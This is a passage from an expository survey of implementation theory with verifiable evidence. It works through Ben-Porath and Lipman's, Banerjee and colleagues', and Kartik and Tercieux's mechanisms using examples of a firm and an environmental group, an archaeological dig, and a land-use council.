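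Balancing the budget can create a problem if agents make side deals, which the theorem ignores. With two agents, the firm cannot profitably pay the group not to challenge a lie, because the group would want at least 12 to give up a successful challenge and the lie is worth only 10 to the firm. But suppose a third agent receives the fines. If the group challenges an honest firm that has no study, the group loses 12 and the third agent gains 25, so they could agree on the challenge in advance and share a profit of 13.

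The fines also have to be large. Ben-Porath and Lipman prove that no mechanism for the firm and the group can work if every transfer is smaller than half the stakes, which in this example means less than 5. If such a mechanism existed, the firm would have an equilibrium strategy for when the threat is low. Whatever the group did against that strategy, the smaller project would have a probability below one half, because otherwise the group could gain at least 5 from a better chance of the smaller project while paying less than 5. The strategy would therefore guarantee the firm the full project more than half the time, which is worth more than any transfer it might have to pay. When the threat is medium, the firm could hide the study and use the same strategy to guarantee itself a payoff above 0, but f would give it exactly 0.

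Adding a second environmental group does not remove this limit if the agents still move one at a time. If the agents have little money, or the law forbids large fines, the planner therefore needs a different mechanism or another kind of penalty.

Theorem 3 uses the goods that the planner is already dividing as the penalty. Take an organisation that has a budget of 100 to divide among its departments, where f gives each department at least 10 in every state. The organisation can replace the fines with these allocations:

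| After a challenge | Transfers replaced (claimant, challenger) | Claimant's budget | Challenger's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant presents the refutation, challenge succeeds | −F, F | 5 | 95 |
| Claimant presents the refutation, challenge fails | −F, −F | 5 | 0 |
| Claimant does not present it, challenge succeeds | −F − ε, F | 0 | 100 |
| Claimant does not present it, challenge fails | −F − ε, −F | 0 | 0 |

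Any money left over goes to the other departments, or remains unspent if there are only two. Each department prefers its normal share to the 5 or 0 it would get if its own claim were challenged, and 5 is enough to make it present its evidence. In general, Theorem 3 requires at least two agents who care only about their own share and always want more, and an f that gives each of them some minimum amount of a divisible good. Outside such settings, transfers can be necessary. For any number of agents, Ben-Porath and Lipman construct a measurable f that no mechanism without transfers can implement.

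### What the planner need not know

A public commission, for example, might advise a planner on which projects to fund. Some members may favour a project near their homes or one that would benefit their friends. The planner wants to use the members' knowledge of the projects but may not know their biases, and the members may not know each other's biases either.

Theorem 5 covers this case. All agents still know the state s, which now describes the facts that matter for f and the evidence each agent has. Each agent's preferences and his beliefs about others' preferences are private. The agents' beliefs need not agree, except about which combinations of preferences are possible. If the planner knows an upper bound on the stakes, the same mechanism implements every measurable f.

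This works because each agent's best choice is the same for all preferences within the bound. An agent who can present the refutation does so because it saves him ε. The next agent challenges a claim if he expects to win F and accepts it if he expects to lose F, since no change of outcome is worth as much as F. Knowing this, the claimant describes his own evidence correctly. The planner doesn't even need to know whose evidence varies, as long as someone's evidence differs whenever f does. This last point requires normality, and Ben-Porath and Lipman describe it as a straightforward extension of their other results but give no formal proof.

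In Moore and Repullo's mechanism, at least one other agent has to know the claimant's preferences to predict what he would choose, whereas in the evidence game the challenger has to know what the claimant can prove.

### When agents are slightly unsure of the state

These results assume that the agents know the state with certainty. Sequential mechanisms can be very sensitive to this assumption because they rely on a stricter notion of equilibrium than Nash to exclude bad outcomes.

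Chung and Ely (2002), in *Implementation with Near-Complete Information*, study another such notion, under which no agent uses a *dominated* strategy, one that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. A strategy that is dominated in one state may be useful in another, so an agent who gives the other state even a tiny probability may have a reason to use it, and a bad equilibrium can return. Chung and Ely prove that if agents are never indifferent between outcomes that affect them differently, only functions that satisfy Maskin monotonicity can be implemented robustly to all small doubts of this kind.

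*Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) gives an example of a sequential game between a buyer and a seller. The good is worth 14 or 10 to the buyer, and the price should equal its value. The buyer announces the value, and the seller may challenge an announcement of 10. After a challenge, the buyer pays a fine of 9 and can buy the good for 6. If he accepts, the seller receives the price and the fine. If he refuses, the seller also pays 9, and a coin toss decides who gets the good. A buyer who values the good at 14 accepts, because a surplus of 8 is better than an even chance of a good worth 14, which has an expected value of 7. A buyer who values it at 10 refuses, because buying would give him a surplus of only 4, while the coin toss has an expected value of 5. If both parties know the value, the buyer announces it truthfully.

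Now suppose the buyer and seller each see only a slightly unreliable signal of the value, and the buyer's signal is much more reliable than the seller's. If the buyer were always honest, a seller who saw a signal of 14 and then heard "10" would conclude that her own signal was wrong, and would not challenge. A buyer who saw a signal of 14 would then do better to say "10", so honesty is not an equilibrium.

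With a different pattern of errors, there is also an equilibrium in which the buyer always says "10" and the seller never challenges. If she did challenge, the buyer would infer that she had seen a sign of 10 and refuse the offer, so she would lose money.

Aghion and colleagues prove that the second problem is general. If a sequential mechanism implements a function that is not Maskin-monotonic, then some arbitrarily small doubts about the state create an equilibrium with a wrong outcome. When preferences are fixed, every f that varies with the state violates monotonicity. But their proof assumes that agents can send the same messages in every state, so it does not show what happens when some messages are evidence.

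The evidence game does avoid one source of trouble. The buyer's last decision depends on what he infers from the seller's challenge, but the firm's last decision does not depend on such an inference. The firm knows whether it has the study, and showing it saves 1 whatever the firm believes about the group. This fits a further result of Chung and Ely, that when agents are certain of their own preferences but have small doubts about everything else, a dominated strategy remains dominated. *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016), a Bank of England working paper, likewise argues that each player typically knows his own preferences better than anyone else does, and therefore studies a narrower class of doubts.

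The group's doubts still matter. Suppose low and medium threats are equally likely, the firm knows which it is, and the group's information is wrong 1% of the time. If the firm were always honest, a group that had seen signs of a medium threat and heard "low" would trust the firm over its own information. It would not challenge, so the firm could safely lie. Always being honest is therefore no longer an equilibrium.

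In an equilibrium close to it, the firm lies about 1% of the time when the threat is medium. If the group sees signs of a medium threat and hears "low", it is then equally likely that the firm lied or that the group is mistaken. The group challenges about 84% of the time in this situation, which makes the firm indifferent between lying and telling the truth. The government chooses the wrong project in about 1% of medium-threat cases, and this share shrinks towards zero as the group's information improves.

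But there is also a bad equilibrium in which the firm always says "low". The group challenges whenever it has seen signs of a medium threat, so a firm with the study expects a payoff of about −2. The firm doesn't switch to "medium" because it expects the group to challenge that claim whatever the group has seen, which would leave the firm with −12. The group would do this if it took an unexpected "medium" for a mistake by a firm without the study. The group can believe this if it has a 1% doubt that the threat is medium, but not if it is certain.

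That belief is far-fetched. A firm without the study gets almost 10 by saying "low" and at most 0 by saying "medium", while a firm with the study would gain from saying "medium" if the group believed it. Many game theorists would exclude the equilibrium for this reason. But the planner would have to assume that the group reasons this way, which the original theorem did not require. The fragility objection therefore applies to the evidence game too, though in a weaker form.

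People may also fail to play such games as the theory predicts. Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, tested Moore and Repullo's mechanism in a laboratory. It failed to produce honest reports in a substantial number of cases, even when the participants knew the good's value exactly. In the evidence game, a firm caught in a lie can hide the study at a cost of only 1, which turns the group's gain of 12 into a loss of 12. A group that fears the firm is spiteful enough to do this may let the lie pass. The government could raise the reward for showing the study, but a larger reward also makes forgery more tempting.

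Banerjee and colleagues point out that their mechanism has no sequential moves, and they cite the fragility of mechanisms that do. If all agents report and present their evidence at the same time, the planner can rely on Nash equilibrium alone. In a finite game of this kind, small doubts about the state cannot create an equilibrium far from every equilibrium that exists without those doubts.

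## One simultaneous report with evidence attached

In a simultaneous mechanism, all agents fill in a form without seeing what the others have written, so each has to attach his evidence before he knows whether there is a false claim to challenge. Ben-Porath and Lipman prove in their Theorem 2 that such a mechanism can implement any measurable f in Nash equilibrium if there are at least three agents, the evidence structure satisfies normality and the planner can make transfers. The transfers can be as small as the planner likes and always add up to zero, and nobody pays anything in equilibrium.

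### Rewarding a lone dissenter who has proof

Their example has three agents and three states. One agent can prove the first state when it is true, another can prove the second, and the last agent never has any evidence. The rare coin from the archaeological expedition fits this pattern. Suppose Carla and Dan dig at separate sites, and Eva is their guide. In state 1 Carla found a coin, in state 2 Dan found one, and in state 3 nobody did. The sponsor wants the dig to continue at Carla's site in state 1 and at Dan's site in state 2, and wants it to stop in state 3. Whoever found a coin can show it, so

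> M_Carla(1) = {S, {1}} and M_Dan(2) = {S, {2}},

and all the other evidence sets are {S}.

Each of the three submits evidence, a state, an outcome he or she would like, and a whole number. Call a report *complete* if it includes all the evidence its author would have in the state it names. The sponsor chooses a small sum ε and applies these rules:

1. If all three submit complete reports of the same state, the sponsor follows f for that state and nobody pays.
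2. If exactly two submit complete reports of the same state, the sponsor still follows f for that state. If the remaining agent's evidence refutes it, he or she receives ε/2 from each of the others.
3. In all other cases, the agent with the highest number gets the outcome he or she asked for, and receives ε/2 from each of the others.

Reporting completely and truthfully is an equilibrium. If one agent changes a report, the other two still agree, so the outcome stays the same. The agent also earns nothing by deviating, because nobody can refute the true state.

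The argument that no bad equilibrium survives starts with rule 3. This rule never applies in equilibrium, because an agent who did not name the highest number could have named a higher one, chosen the outcome and received ε instead of paying ε/2. Rule 2 never applies in equilibrium either, because one of the two agents who agree could switch to the state that nobody has named, ask for the outcome the sponsor was going to choose anyway, and name the highest number. Rule 3 would then give that agent the same outcome and an extra ε.

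In equilibrium, then, all three must submit complete reports of the same state. If they name state 1, Carla has attached a coin, so the state is 1. The same goes for Dan and state 2. If they falsely name state 3, either Carla or Dan has a coin and can earn ε by showing it.

The last step works for any number of states. Suppose all agents claim c and attach E_i*(c), but the true state is s and f(c) differs from f(s). Every agent i has E_i*(c) in s, and therefore has all the evidence he would have in c, so M_i(c) ⊆ M_i(s). By measurability, some agent's evidence differs between the two states, so he has evidence in s that he would lack in c, and he can use it to refute c and collect the reward.

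For the general proof, Ben-Porath and Lipman adjust the payments so that the numbers matter whenever any two reports disagree. An agent who refutes the others gets only ε/2, and another ε/2 goes to whichever of the others named the highest number. If a lone dissenter refutes nothing, that other agent gets the whole ε. This lets the proof cover *mixed strategies*, in which agents choose their messages at random. If there is any chance of a disagreement, someone gains by naming a higher number, so in equilibrium the probability of disagreement is zero.

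### Why small payments can be enough

In the sequential game between the firm and the environmental group, the fines had to outweigh the value of the project. In the simultaneous mechanism, a lone dissenter cannot change the outcome, so the mechanism only requires that an agent with proof prefer more money to less. The planner doesn't need to know anything else about preferences, not even an upper bound on the stakes.

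Theorem 4 states this formally, with private preferences and beliefs modeled as in Theorem 5. The mechanism of Theorem 2 implements every measurable f in *Bayes–Nash equilibrium*, in which each agent's strategy is his best choice on average, given his beliefs about the others. An agent who doesn't know what another agent wants is in much the same position as one facing an agent who chooses messages at random, and the proof of Theorem 2 already covers that case.

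Theorem 2 also covers functions that violate Maskin monotonicity. To reconcile this with Maskin's theorem, Ben-Porath and Lipman again treat evidence as part of the outcome, so that the prescribed outcome in state s becomes f(s) together with E_i*(s) from every agent. As before, K is the imagined cost of presenting evidence that an agent lacks. Now suppose the state changes from s to s′ and agent i's evidence changes with it:

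- If he lacks E_i*(s) in s′, presenting it would cost him K, so he would rather present the evidence he has.
- If he has everything he had in s and more, he would gladly present E_i*(s′) for a payment ε smaller than K. In state s, the same offer would have cost him K − ε.

In both cases, the outcome prescribed for s has fallen in the agent's ranking. If f is measurable, this happens for some agent whenever f prescribes a different outcome, so the extended version of f is Maskin-monotonic even if f is not.

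When the reward is very small, the result depends heavily on the definition of equilibrium. Suppose Carla found a coin but wants the dig to stop, perhaps so that she can come back alone. If all three report that nobody found anything, she can earn ε by showing the coin, and the sponsor will still stop the dig. The theory predicts that she takes the money, so this agreement cannot be an equilibrium. In the equilibrium that remains, all three report her coin and the dig goes on. Carla loses something valuable because the others couldn't rely on her to turn down a few cents. If avoiding the embarrassment of betraying them matters more to her than ε, the false agreement survives. The sponsor can prevent this by raising ε, as long as it stays below the cost of forging a coin.

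### The trouble with integer games

Rule 3 is an *integer game*, a contest in which the highest number wins. It removes equilibria because, whatever numbers the agents choose, a loser could have won by choosing a higher one. But, as Banerjee and colleagues note, an agent has no best reply if another agent chooses at random and might name any whole number, since a higher number always gives a better chance of winning.

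Jackson (1992), in *Implementation in Undominated Strategies*, showed how much can depend on such devices. Assuming only that agents avoid dominated strategies, he proved that every social choice rule can be implemented if the planner may use any mechanism and preferences satisfy a basic condition. He used an example to show that the strength of this result comes from mechanisms that reward the highest integer, which he calls a "tail-chasing" construction. Without such mechanisms, the planner can implement a social choice function only if it is *strategy-proof*, meaning that no agent gains by misreporting his preferences, whatever the others report.

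A real form would need an upper limit on the numbers. Suppose the sponsor accepts numbers up to 1,000 and settles ties in Eva's favour. Nobody has found a coin, but Eva and Dan both want the dig to continue at Dan's site. Eva claims that Carla found a coin. Carla and Dan each claim to have found one, but attach no evidence. All three write 1,000. Only Eva's report is complete, so rule 3 applies, she wins the tie, and the dig continues at Dan's site.

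This is an equilibrium with the wrong outcome. Eva already has what she wants. Carla cannot beat 1,000, and she would need a coin to submit a complete report that agreed with Eva's. Dan could agree with Eva by reporting that Carla found a coin, but that would move the dig to Carla's site.

Some mechanisms replace the integer game with a *modulo game*, which uses only a few numbers. For example, three agents each name 1, 2 or 3, and the remainder when the total is divided by 3 determines the winner. An agent who knows the other two numbers can always make himself the winner, so no fixed set of choices is stable. But if all three choose at random with equal probabilities, each wins a third of the time and none can improve on that. Banerjee and colleagues point out that a modulo game therefore has an unwanted equilibrium in mixed strategies.

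Integer games also weaken one advantage of moving simultaneously, which is protection against small doubts about the state. This protection is guaranteed for finite games, so the guarantee does not cover Theorem 2, whose integer game lets players choose from infinitely many numbers.

### Where small payments fail

If the only agents are the firm and one environmental group, some payments must be at least half the stakes. The same is true for the firm and two groups if the agents move one at a time. In Ben-Porath and Lipman's proof, the stakes are still 10 for each agent, and only the firm ever has evidence.

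Suppose that all payments are smaller than 5, and that the game gives the right result under a low threat, which is the full project. Consider the last agent to move:

- If this is one of the groups, none of its options can lead to the smaller project. The group would choose such an option, because it values the smaller project at 10 more and two payments below 5 differ by less than 10. The group has the same options under a medium threat, so the result is again the full project.
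- If it is the firm, it has some option that leads to the full project. It still has that option under a medium threat, and no difference in payments can persuade it to choose the smaller project.

The same reasoning applies to the agent who moves just before, and so on back to the start. The firm therefore gets the full project under a medium threat too. When all three report simultaneously, the firm cannot secure that outcome because the two groups can outvote it.

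Some payments are necessary, however small. Suppose a simultaneous mechanism without payments for the firm and any number of environmental groups has an equilibrium with the full project when the threat is low. No group can get the smaller project by changing its own report, or it would do so. Now suppose the threat is medium and everyone reports as before. The groups still have no evidence, so they have no new options. The firm could attach its study, but it already has the project it likes best. The same reports are therefore an equilibrium with the wrong project. A reward for refuting the others breaks this equilibrium because the firm then gains by attaching its study. Ben-Porath and Lipman extend the argument for payments to mechanisms with several stages.

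### Lies that others can refute, only the liar can refute, or nobody can refute

Banerjee and colleagues use a *direct revelation mechanism*, in which each agent submits only a state and one piece of evidence, without an integer game. They prove in Theorem 1 that such a mechanism can implement f in Nash equilibrium, including mixed strategies, if and only if f is measurable. The theorem assumes at least two agents, normality and a known bound on the stakes. Measurability is necessary because one mechanism must work for all preferences within the bound, including preferences that never change.

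The mechanism treats false claims differently depending on who can refute them. Let s be the true state and c a false claim by agent i. States in which all agents have the same evidence count as a single state, which does no harm because f is the same in all of them. The claim c is

- an *other-refutable* lie if some other agent can refute it, so that M_j(s) ⊈ M_j(c) for some j ≠ i;
- a *self-refutable* lie if agent i can refute it and nobody else can;
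- a *nonrefutable* lie if nobody can refute it, so that M_j(s) ⊆ M_j(c) for every agent j.

The classification of a lie depends on both the claim and who makes it. In the example with three threat levels, only the firm has evidence when the threat is medium, so the same claim of "low" is a different kind of lie for each agent.

| Threat is medium | Claim of "low" | Claim of "high" |
|---|---|---|
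| Firm | self-refutable | nonrefutable |
| Environmental group | other-refutable | nonrefutable |

Nobody can refute "high", but both agents would have proof if the threat were high, so the government can notice when it is missing. Agent j *supports* a claim c if he presents at least as much evidence as he would have in c, that is, if E_j ⊆ E_j*(c), where E_j is the evidence he presents.

A nonrefutable lie always lacks at least one agent's support. If the true state is s and nobody can refute the lie c, every agent would have at least as much evidence in c as he has in s, and some agent would have more because c and s are different states. That extra evidence would refute s, so he cannot have it when s is true.

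### Four payments

Let n be the number of agents, and choose the unit of money so that any change of outcome is worth less than 1 to every agent. Agent i submits a claim c_i and evidence E_i. The planner carries out f(c_1), the outcome prescribed for the first agent's claim, and makes the payments below. The symbol # is the number of states in a set.

| Payment | Amount for agent i | Condition |
|---|---|---|
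| Refutation, R_ij | −(2n + 1) | c_i ∉ E_j and c_j ∈ E_i |
| Refutation, R_ij | +(2n + 1) | c_i ∈ E_j and c_j ∉ E_i |
| Support, U_i | −n | E_j ⊈ E_j*(c_i) for some agent j |
| Disagreement, D_ij | −1 | E_i*(c_i) ≠ E_i*(c_j) |
| Disclosure, W_i | −#E_i / #S | E_j ⊈ E_j*(c_k) for some agents j and k |

Each payment is zero if its condition does not hold, and the total transfer to agent i is

> t_i = U_i + W_i + Σ_{j ≠ i} (R_ij + D_ij).

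Under the refutation payment, an agent whose claim is false pays 2n + 1 to anyone who refutes it, unless the two refute each other. The support payment fines an agent if anyone, including himself, fails to support his claim. The disagreement payment fines him 1 for each other agent whose claim implies something different about his own evidence. The disclosure payment applies to everyone if any claim lacks support, and is smaller for agents whose evidence rules out more states.

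An agent never loses by attaching more evidence to the same claim. Extra evidence can refute and support more claims, does not affect disagreements, and can only reduce the disclosure fine.

### The firm and the group under a medium threat

With two agents and three states, the refutation payment is 5, the support fine is 2, the disagreement fine is 1 and the disclosure fine is at most 1. Let the firm be the first agent, so that the project depends on its claim. Suppose the threat is medium and both agents present all their evidence, which means that the firm attaches its study and the group attaches nothing. Start with the cases in which only one of them lies:

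- If the group says "low", the study refutes it, and the group pays the firm 5. The firm pays a disagreement fine of 1, because the group's claim implies that the study does not exist.
- If the group says "high", its claim lacks support. It pays 2 for that, 1 for disagreement and 1 for disclosure, because it has ruled out none of the three states. The firm pays 1 for disagreement and ⅔ for disclosure, because the study rules out one state and leaves two.
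- If the firm says "high", it pays 2 for lack of support, 1 for disagreement and ⅔ for disclosure. The group pays 1 for disagreement and 1 for disclosure.
- If the firm says "low", it pays only the disagreement fine of 1. The group cannot refute the claim, and the claim needs no evidence to support it.

The next table gives the transfers for all nine combinations of claims, with the firm's first.

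| Transfers to firm, group | Group says "low" | Group says "medium" | Group says "high" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Firm says "low"** | 5, −5 | −1, 0 | −1⅔, −4 |
| **Firm says "medium"** | 4, −5 | 0, 0 | −1⅔, −4 |
| **Firm says "high"** | 1⅓, −7 | −3⅔, −2 | −2⅔, −3 |

The group's claim does not affect the project, so the group does best by saying "medium" whatever the firm says. When the group says "medium", a firm that says "low" gains less than 1 from the larger project but pays 1, so the firm also tells the truth.

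The table assumes that the firm attaches its study, which it would rather not do if the study could cost it the full project. The full proof has to rule out equilibria in which the firm hides the study, or in which either agent lies only some of the time. It eliminates the lies in a particular order:

1. **The group never says "low".** If it did so even once in a thousand times, the firm would always attach the study, because this costs nothing and might earn 5. The group would then lose 5 every time it said "low". Switching to "medium" would save this and could cost at most 2 for support, 1 for disagreement and 1 for disclosure. In general, an agent who gives up an other-refutable lie could also lose up to 1 through the change of outcome, which is why the payment has to be as large as 2n + 1.
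2. **Neither agent says "high".** Nobody can support this claim, so everyone pays for disclosure whenever someone makes it. An agent who expects this attaches all his evidence. The study is then on the table and supports "medium", so the liar can save 2 by telling the truth. This costs at most 1 in disagreement fines and less than 1 through the change of outcome.
3. **The firm attaches its study.** The group now always says "medium". If the firm hid the study, the group's claim would lack support and the firm would pay a disclosure fine of 1. Attaching the study would save at least ⅓.
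4. **The firm does not say "low".** The group's claim implies that the firm has a study, while the firm's claim implies that it has none. The disagreement fine of 1 outweighs any gain from the larger project.

With more agents and states, a self-refutable lie might also overstate what some other agent can prove. Since everyone presents all their evidence by that stage, the claim would lack support and the liar would pay the support fine, n.

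The firm is most tempted by a lie that both agents tell together. If both say "low" and the firm attaches nothing, it gets the full project and nobody pays. But if the firm attaches the study, it collects 5 from the group and the project stays the same. In Theorem 2, Carla gained only a few cents by breaking a similar agreement, whereas here the firm's reward is more than five times what any change of project is worth to it.

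The truth is also the only outcome that survives *iterated elimination of weakly dominated strategies*. Suppose each agent realises that attaching all his evidence can never hurt him, and expects the others to realise this too. They then face the game in the table. The group rules out "low" and "high", and a firm that foresees this says "medium". The agents can work this out without first agreeing on which equilibrium to expect.

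### Why punishing lies is not enough

Banerjee and colleagues stress that the planner cannot eliminate bad equilibria simply by fining the agents heavily for every combination of reports that looks wrong, because a bad combination stops being an equilibrium only if some agent can do better by changing his report alone.

Suppose the government replaces the four payments with a single rule that both agents pay 100 if either claim lacks support. It also bases the project on the group's claim instead of the firm's. The threat is medium, but both agents say "high", so the government scraps the project and fines them both. Neither agent can avoid the fine by switching to "medium" alone, because the other's claim would still lack support. The firm's switch would also leave the project unchanged. This is an equilibrium with the wrong project and the largest possible fines.

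The four payments avoid this trap because the only claim that affects an agent's support fine is his own. A liar can therefore escape the fine by switching to the truth, without waiting for the others to change their claims. This works only if the others support the truth. If the firm hid its study, a group that switched from "high" to "medium" would still pay 2. The disclosure payment changes the firm's fine by only ⅓, but that is enough to make the firm attach the study whenever "high" is a possible claim.

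The mechanism does not fine a firm for contradicting itself by saying "low" and attaching its study. Such a fine would give a firm that says "low" a reason to hide the study, and the later checks all depend on the study. The planner can directly reward agents for presenting more evidence, but not for naming the true state, which it does not know. The mechanism therefore collects the evidence first and uses it to check the claims.

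Normality matters for the same reason. If the firm had two documents but could attach only one, the document that refuted the group's claim might not be the one that supported the truth. For such cases, Banerjee and colleagues have a separate mechanism in which each agent submits two pieces of evidence, but it requires a stronger condition than measurability. They also adapt their approach to evidence that is costly to present and to contracts that the parties can renegotiate.

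### Who receives the money, and how much

Most of the fines in the two-agent example go to the government. With at least three agents, the planner can give all the money back to the agents. Refutation payments already pass from one agent to another, and disagreement fines can go to all agents in equal shares. The support fine needs more care, because an agent who could share in another agent's fine for an unsupported claim might withhold evidence to keep the claim unsupported. The planner therefore divides the fine among the other agents who supported the claim, and shares it among everyone only if none of them did. Disclosure fines go to the agent whose claim lacks support, who still loses far more than he receives.

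The payments can become very large as the number of agents grows. With ten agents, each refutation payment is 21 times the most that any change of outcome could be worth to an agent. If all nine others refute his claim, he owes 189 times that amount. Nobody pays this in equilibrium, but the threat works only if he could pay it. In the sequential mechanism, a fine slightly larger than the stakes is enough.

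With at least three agents, the planner can make the payments as small as it likes by using a lottery. This is Theorem 2 of Banerjee and colleagues, which adapts a technique from Dilip Abreu and Hitoshi Matsushima. The lottery splits the decision into many parts, so that an agent who lies about one part gains very little. Each agent submits three things:

1. **A claim and evidence for the direct mechanism.** This mechanism decides the outcome with a small probability p, and the planner multiplies all its payments by p.
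2. **A reference claim.** An agent pays α if it differs from the claim that the next agent made in the direct mechanism.
3. **A claim for each of K rounds.** If the direct mechanism does not decide the outcome, the planner picks one of these rounds at random. It follows f for the state that all agents, or all but one, name in that round. If there is no such state, it uses a fixed lottery over outcomes.

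Two more fines apply to the rounds. If the reference claims are unanimous, an agent pays β for departing from them in the first round in which anyone does. He also pays γ for every round in which the others all agree and he disagrees with them.

The direct mechanism still produces true claims, because p reduces the stakes and the payments in the same proportion. To avoid paying α, each agent then also makes a true reference claim. Now suppose someone lies in one of the K rounds, and consider the first round in which this happens. If several agents lie in that round, any one of them could save β by telling the truth. This would cost him at most 1/K through the change of outcome, and possibly γ. If only one agent lies, the others outvote him, so he pays γ for nothing. There can therefore be no first lie, and all the claims are true, provided that

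> α > β > 1/K + γ and γ > 0.

Apart from the payments in the direct mechanism, an agent can lose at most α + β + Kγ. With enough rounds, the planner can make this as small as it wants. Suppose there are three agents and the planner wants to keep every payment below 1% of the stakes. It could use 1,000 rounds, with α = 0.003, β = 0.0011 and γ = 0.000003, so that an agent loses at most 0.0071 in these payments. An agent can lose at most 20 in the direct mechanism, so setting p = 0.0001 adds no more than 0.002. In equilibrium the lottery doesn't affect the outcome, because the direct mechanism and all the rounds lead to f(s). However, each agent has to name the state 1,002 times.

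## Combining evidence with preferences: evidence-monotonicity

The mechanisms of Ben-Porath and Lipman and of Banerjee and colleagues work whatever the agents' preferences are. This makes them robust, but it also means they don't use anything the planner knows about how preferences change with the state. Kartik and Tercieux ask what a planner can achieve by using preferences and evidence together.

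Suppose a council must decide how to use a piece of land. It can allow houses, create a nature reserve or a park, or leave the land as farmland. It consults two developers and two farmers, who all know the state. The developers always rank houses first and farmland last, and the farmers always rank farmland first and houses last. All four agree on whether the reserve is better than the park, but their view depends on the state. If rare birds nest on the land, the first developer has photographs of them. Nobody else ever has evidence.

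| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare birds nest there | yes | yes | no |
| All four prefer | reserve to park | park to reserve | reserve to park |
| First developer can prove | S, {1, 2} | S, {1, 2} | S |
| Council wants | reserve | park | park |

This f has the structure of one of Kartik and Tercieux's examples. It is not measurable, because the evidence is the same in states 1 and 2. It is not Maskin-monotonic either, because preferences are the same in states 1 and 3. But the council can implement it by using preferences to separate states 1 and 2, and the photographs to separate states 1 and 3.

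### Packages of an outcome and evidence

Kartik and Tercieux allow an agent to present any evidence in any state, but at a cost. Write c_i(E, s) for what it costs agent i to present evidence E in state s. If evidence is hard, this cost is zero when E is in M_i(s), and otherwise it is larger than any change of outcome could be worth to him, so he never presents evidence he lacks. The cost can also be moderate, as it is for a student who takes a degree to impress employers. In the usual case, an agent's total payoff is

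> U_i(a, E, s) = u_i(a, s) − c_i(E, s).

Agents therefore compare packages, each made up of an outcome and the evidence they present themselves. An f is *evidence-monotonic* if we can assign each agent i, in each state s, a piece of costless evidence e_i(s) such that for all states s and s′:

> If, for every agent i, every outcome b and every piece of evidence E, U_i(f(s), e_i(s), s) ≥ U_i(b, E, s) implies U_i(f(s), e_i(s), s′) ≥ U_i(b, E, s′), then f(s′) = f(s).

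The assigned evidence e_i(s) is what agent i will present in equilibrium when the state is s. As with Maskin monotonicity, the condition is easier to understand the other way round. If f(s′) differs from f(s), there must be some agent i and some package (b, E) with

> U_i(f(s), e_i(s), s) ≥ U_i(b, E, s) and U_i(b, E, s′) > U_i(f(s), e_i(s), s′).

If the agents all behave as though the state were s when it is really s′, at least one of them must want a different package that he would not have wanted in s. The planner can then offer him that package without tempting him to ask for it in s.

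Every Maskin-monotonic f is evidence-monotonic, at least when payoffs have this form. If an agent's ranking of two outcomes reverses, the planner can pair each outcome with the same evidence e_i(s), so the cost of the evidence cancels out. If all messages are cheap talk, there are no costs, so the two conditions are the same.

Kartik and Tercieux show (Theorem 1) that a planner can fully implement f in Nash equilibrium only if f is evidence-monotonic. Their definition of full implementation also requires agents to present only costless evidence in equilibrium, which they always do when evidence is hard.

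The proof extends Maskin's. Suppose a mechanism implements f. For each state s, choose an equilibrium that gives f(s), and let e_i(s) be the evidence that agent i presents in it. In state s, no agent can reach a better package by changing his message or his evidence. Suppose the state is instead s′, and each agent still likes (f(s), e_i(s)) at least as much as every package he liked no better in s. Each agent can reach the same packages on his own as before, so the same messages and evidence are still an equilibrium, and they give f(s). Every equilibrium in s′ must give f(s′), so f(s) = f(s′).

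### The three rules of the mechanism

Evidence-monotonicity is also sufficient if there are at least three agents and the environment is *economic*, which means that in every state, whatever the outcome, at least two agents would prefer something else (Theorem 2). With three or more agents, a planner can make any environment economic by allowing payments, which can be arbitrarily small and can always add up to zero. The land example is economic without payments because no outcome is the favourite of more than two people.

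Each agent submits evidence, a state, an outcome and a whole number, and the planner applies these rules:

1. If all agents submit the same state s, the outcome f(s), the same number, and their assigned evidence e_i(s), the planner chooses f(s).
2. If all agents but one do this, the planner checks the outcome that the remaining agent has asked for. He gets it if, in state s, he would like it no better than f(s), taking into account the cost of the evidence he has presented. Otherwise the planner chooses f(s).
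3. In all other cases, the agent with the highest number gets the outcome he asked for.

As in Maskin's construction, truth-telling is an equilibrium because a lone dissenter can obtain only packages he likes no better than what he already has.

No equilibrium falls under rule 2 or rule 3. In an economic environment, at least two agents would prefer another outcome, and at least one of them is not the lone dissenter of rule 2. That agent can change his report so that rule 3 applies, name the highest number, and get his favourite outcome. All agents could still agree on a false state s and present the corresponding evidence. If f prescribes a different outcome for the true state, evidence-monotonicity guarantees that some agent prefers a package (b, E) that he would not have preferred in s. He can then present E, ask for b, and get it under rule 2.

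In the land example, suppose the state is 1 but all four people report state 3, which would lead to a park. The first developer can attach his photographs and ask for houses. The photographs would not exist in state 3, so the council treats the request as one he would never have made in that state and allows the houses. Now suppose the state is 2 but all four report state 1, with the photographs attached. Any of them can ask for the park. That person would have liked the park less than the reserve in state 1, so the council agrees.

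Ben-Porath and Lipman's simultaneous mechanism pays a dissenter who has proof, without changing the outcome. Under Kartik and Tercieux's rules, the reward is a different outcome, and the council may have to threaten to build houses next to the nests of rare birds. To apply rule 2, the council also has to know how each person would rank the packages in each state. Ben-Porath and Lipman point out that Kartik and Tercieux's use of preferences makes their approach less robust to what the planner knows about those preferences.

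The argument above covers only equilibria in which agents do not randomise, but Kartik and Tercieux note that standard methods extend it to mixed strategies. With only two agents, an environment is economic only if neither agent ever gets his favourite outcome. This requirement is strict, but they mention that a weaker version is enough if the planner also has a suitably bad outcome available.

Rule 3 is an integer game and has the usual drawbacks of one. Banerjee and colleagues avoid it by adapting their direct mechanism. The adapted mechanism implements f in pure strategies but must still work for all preferences within a known bound, so they require f to satisfy evidence-monotonicity even if the agents' rankings of outcomes never change. This requirement rules out the f in the land example.

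If evidence is hard, Theorem 3 replaces the economic environment assumption with Maskin's no-veto-power condition. An equilibrium can then fall under rule 2 or rule 3, but only if all agents, or all but one, get their favourite outcome, and in that case f prescribes the same outcome. Cheap talk is a special case of hard evidence, so the theorem includes Maskin's result.

The no-veto-power condition does not guarantee implementation when agents can produce evidence at a moderate cost. Kartik and Tercieux construct an example with two states and three agents in which the planner can separate the states only by making one agent's better outcome depend on costly evidence. In one state, the other two agents then get their favourite outcome and have no reason to deviate, while the first agent keeps producing the evidence because he cannot get the outcome without it. The outcome is right, but the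 evidence cost serves no purpose, so this does not count as implementation.

### How hard evidence exposes a false claim

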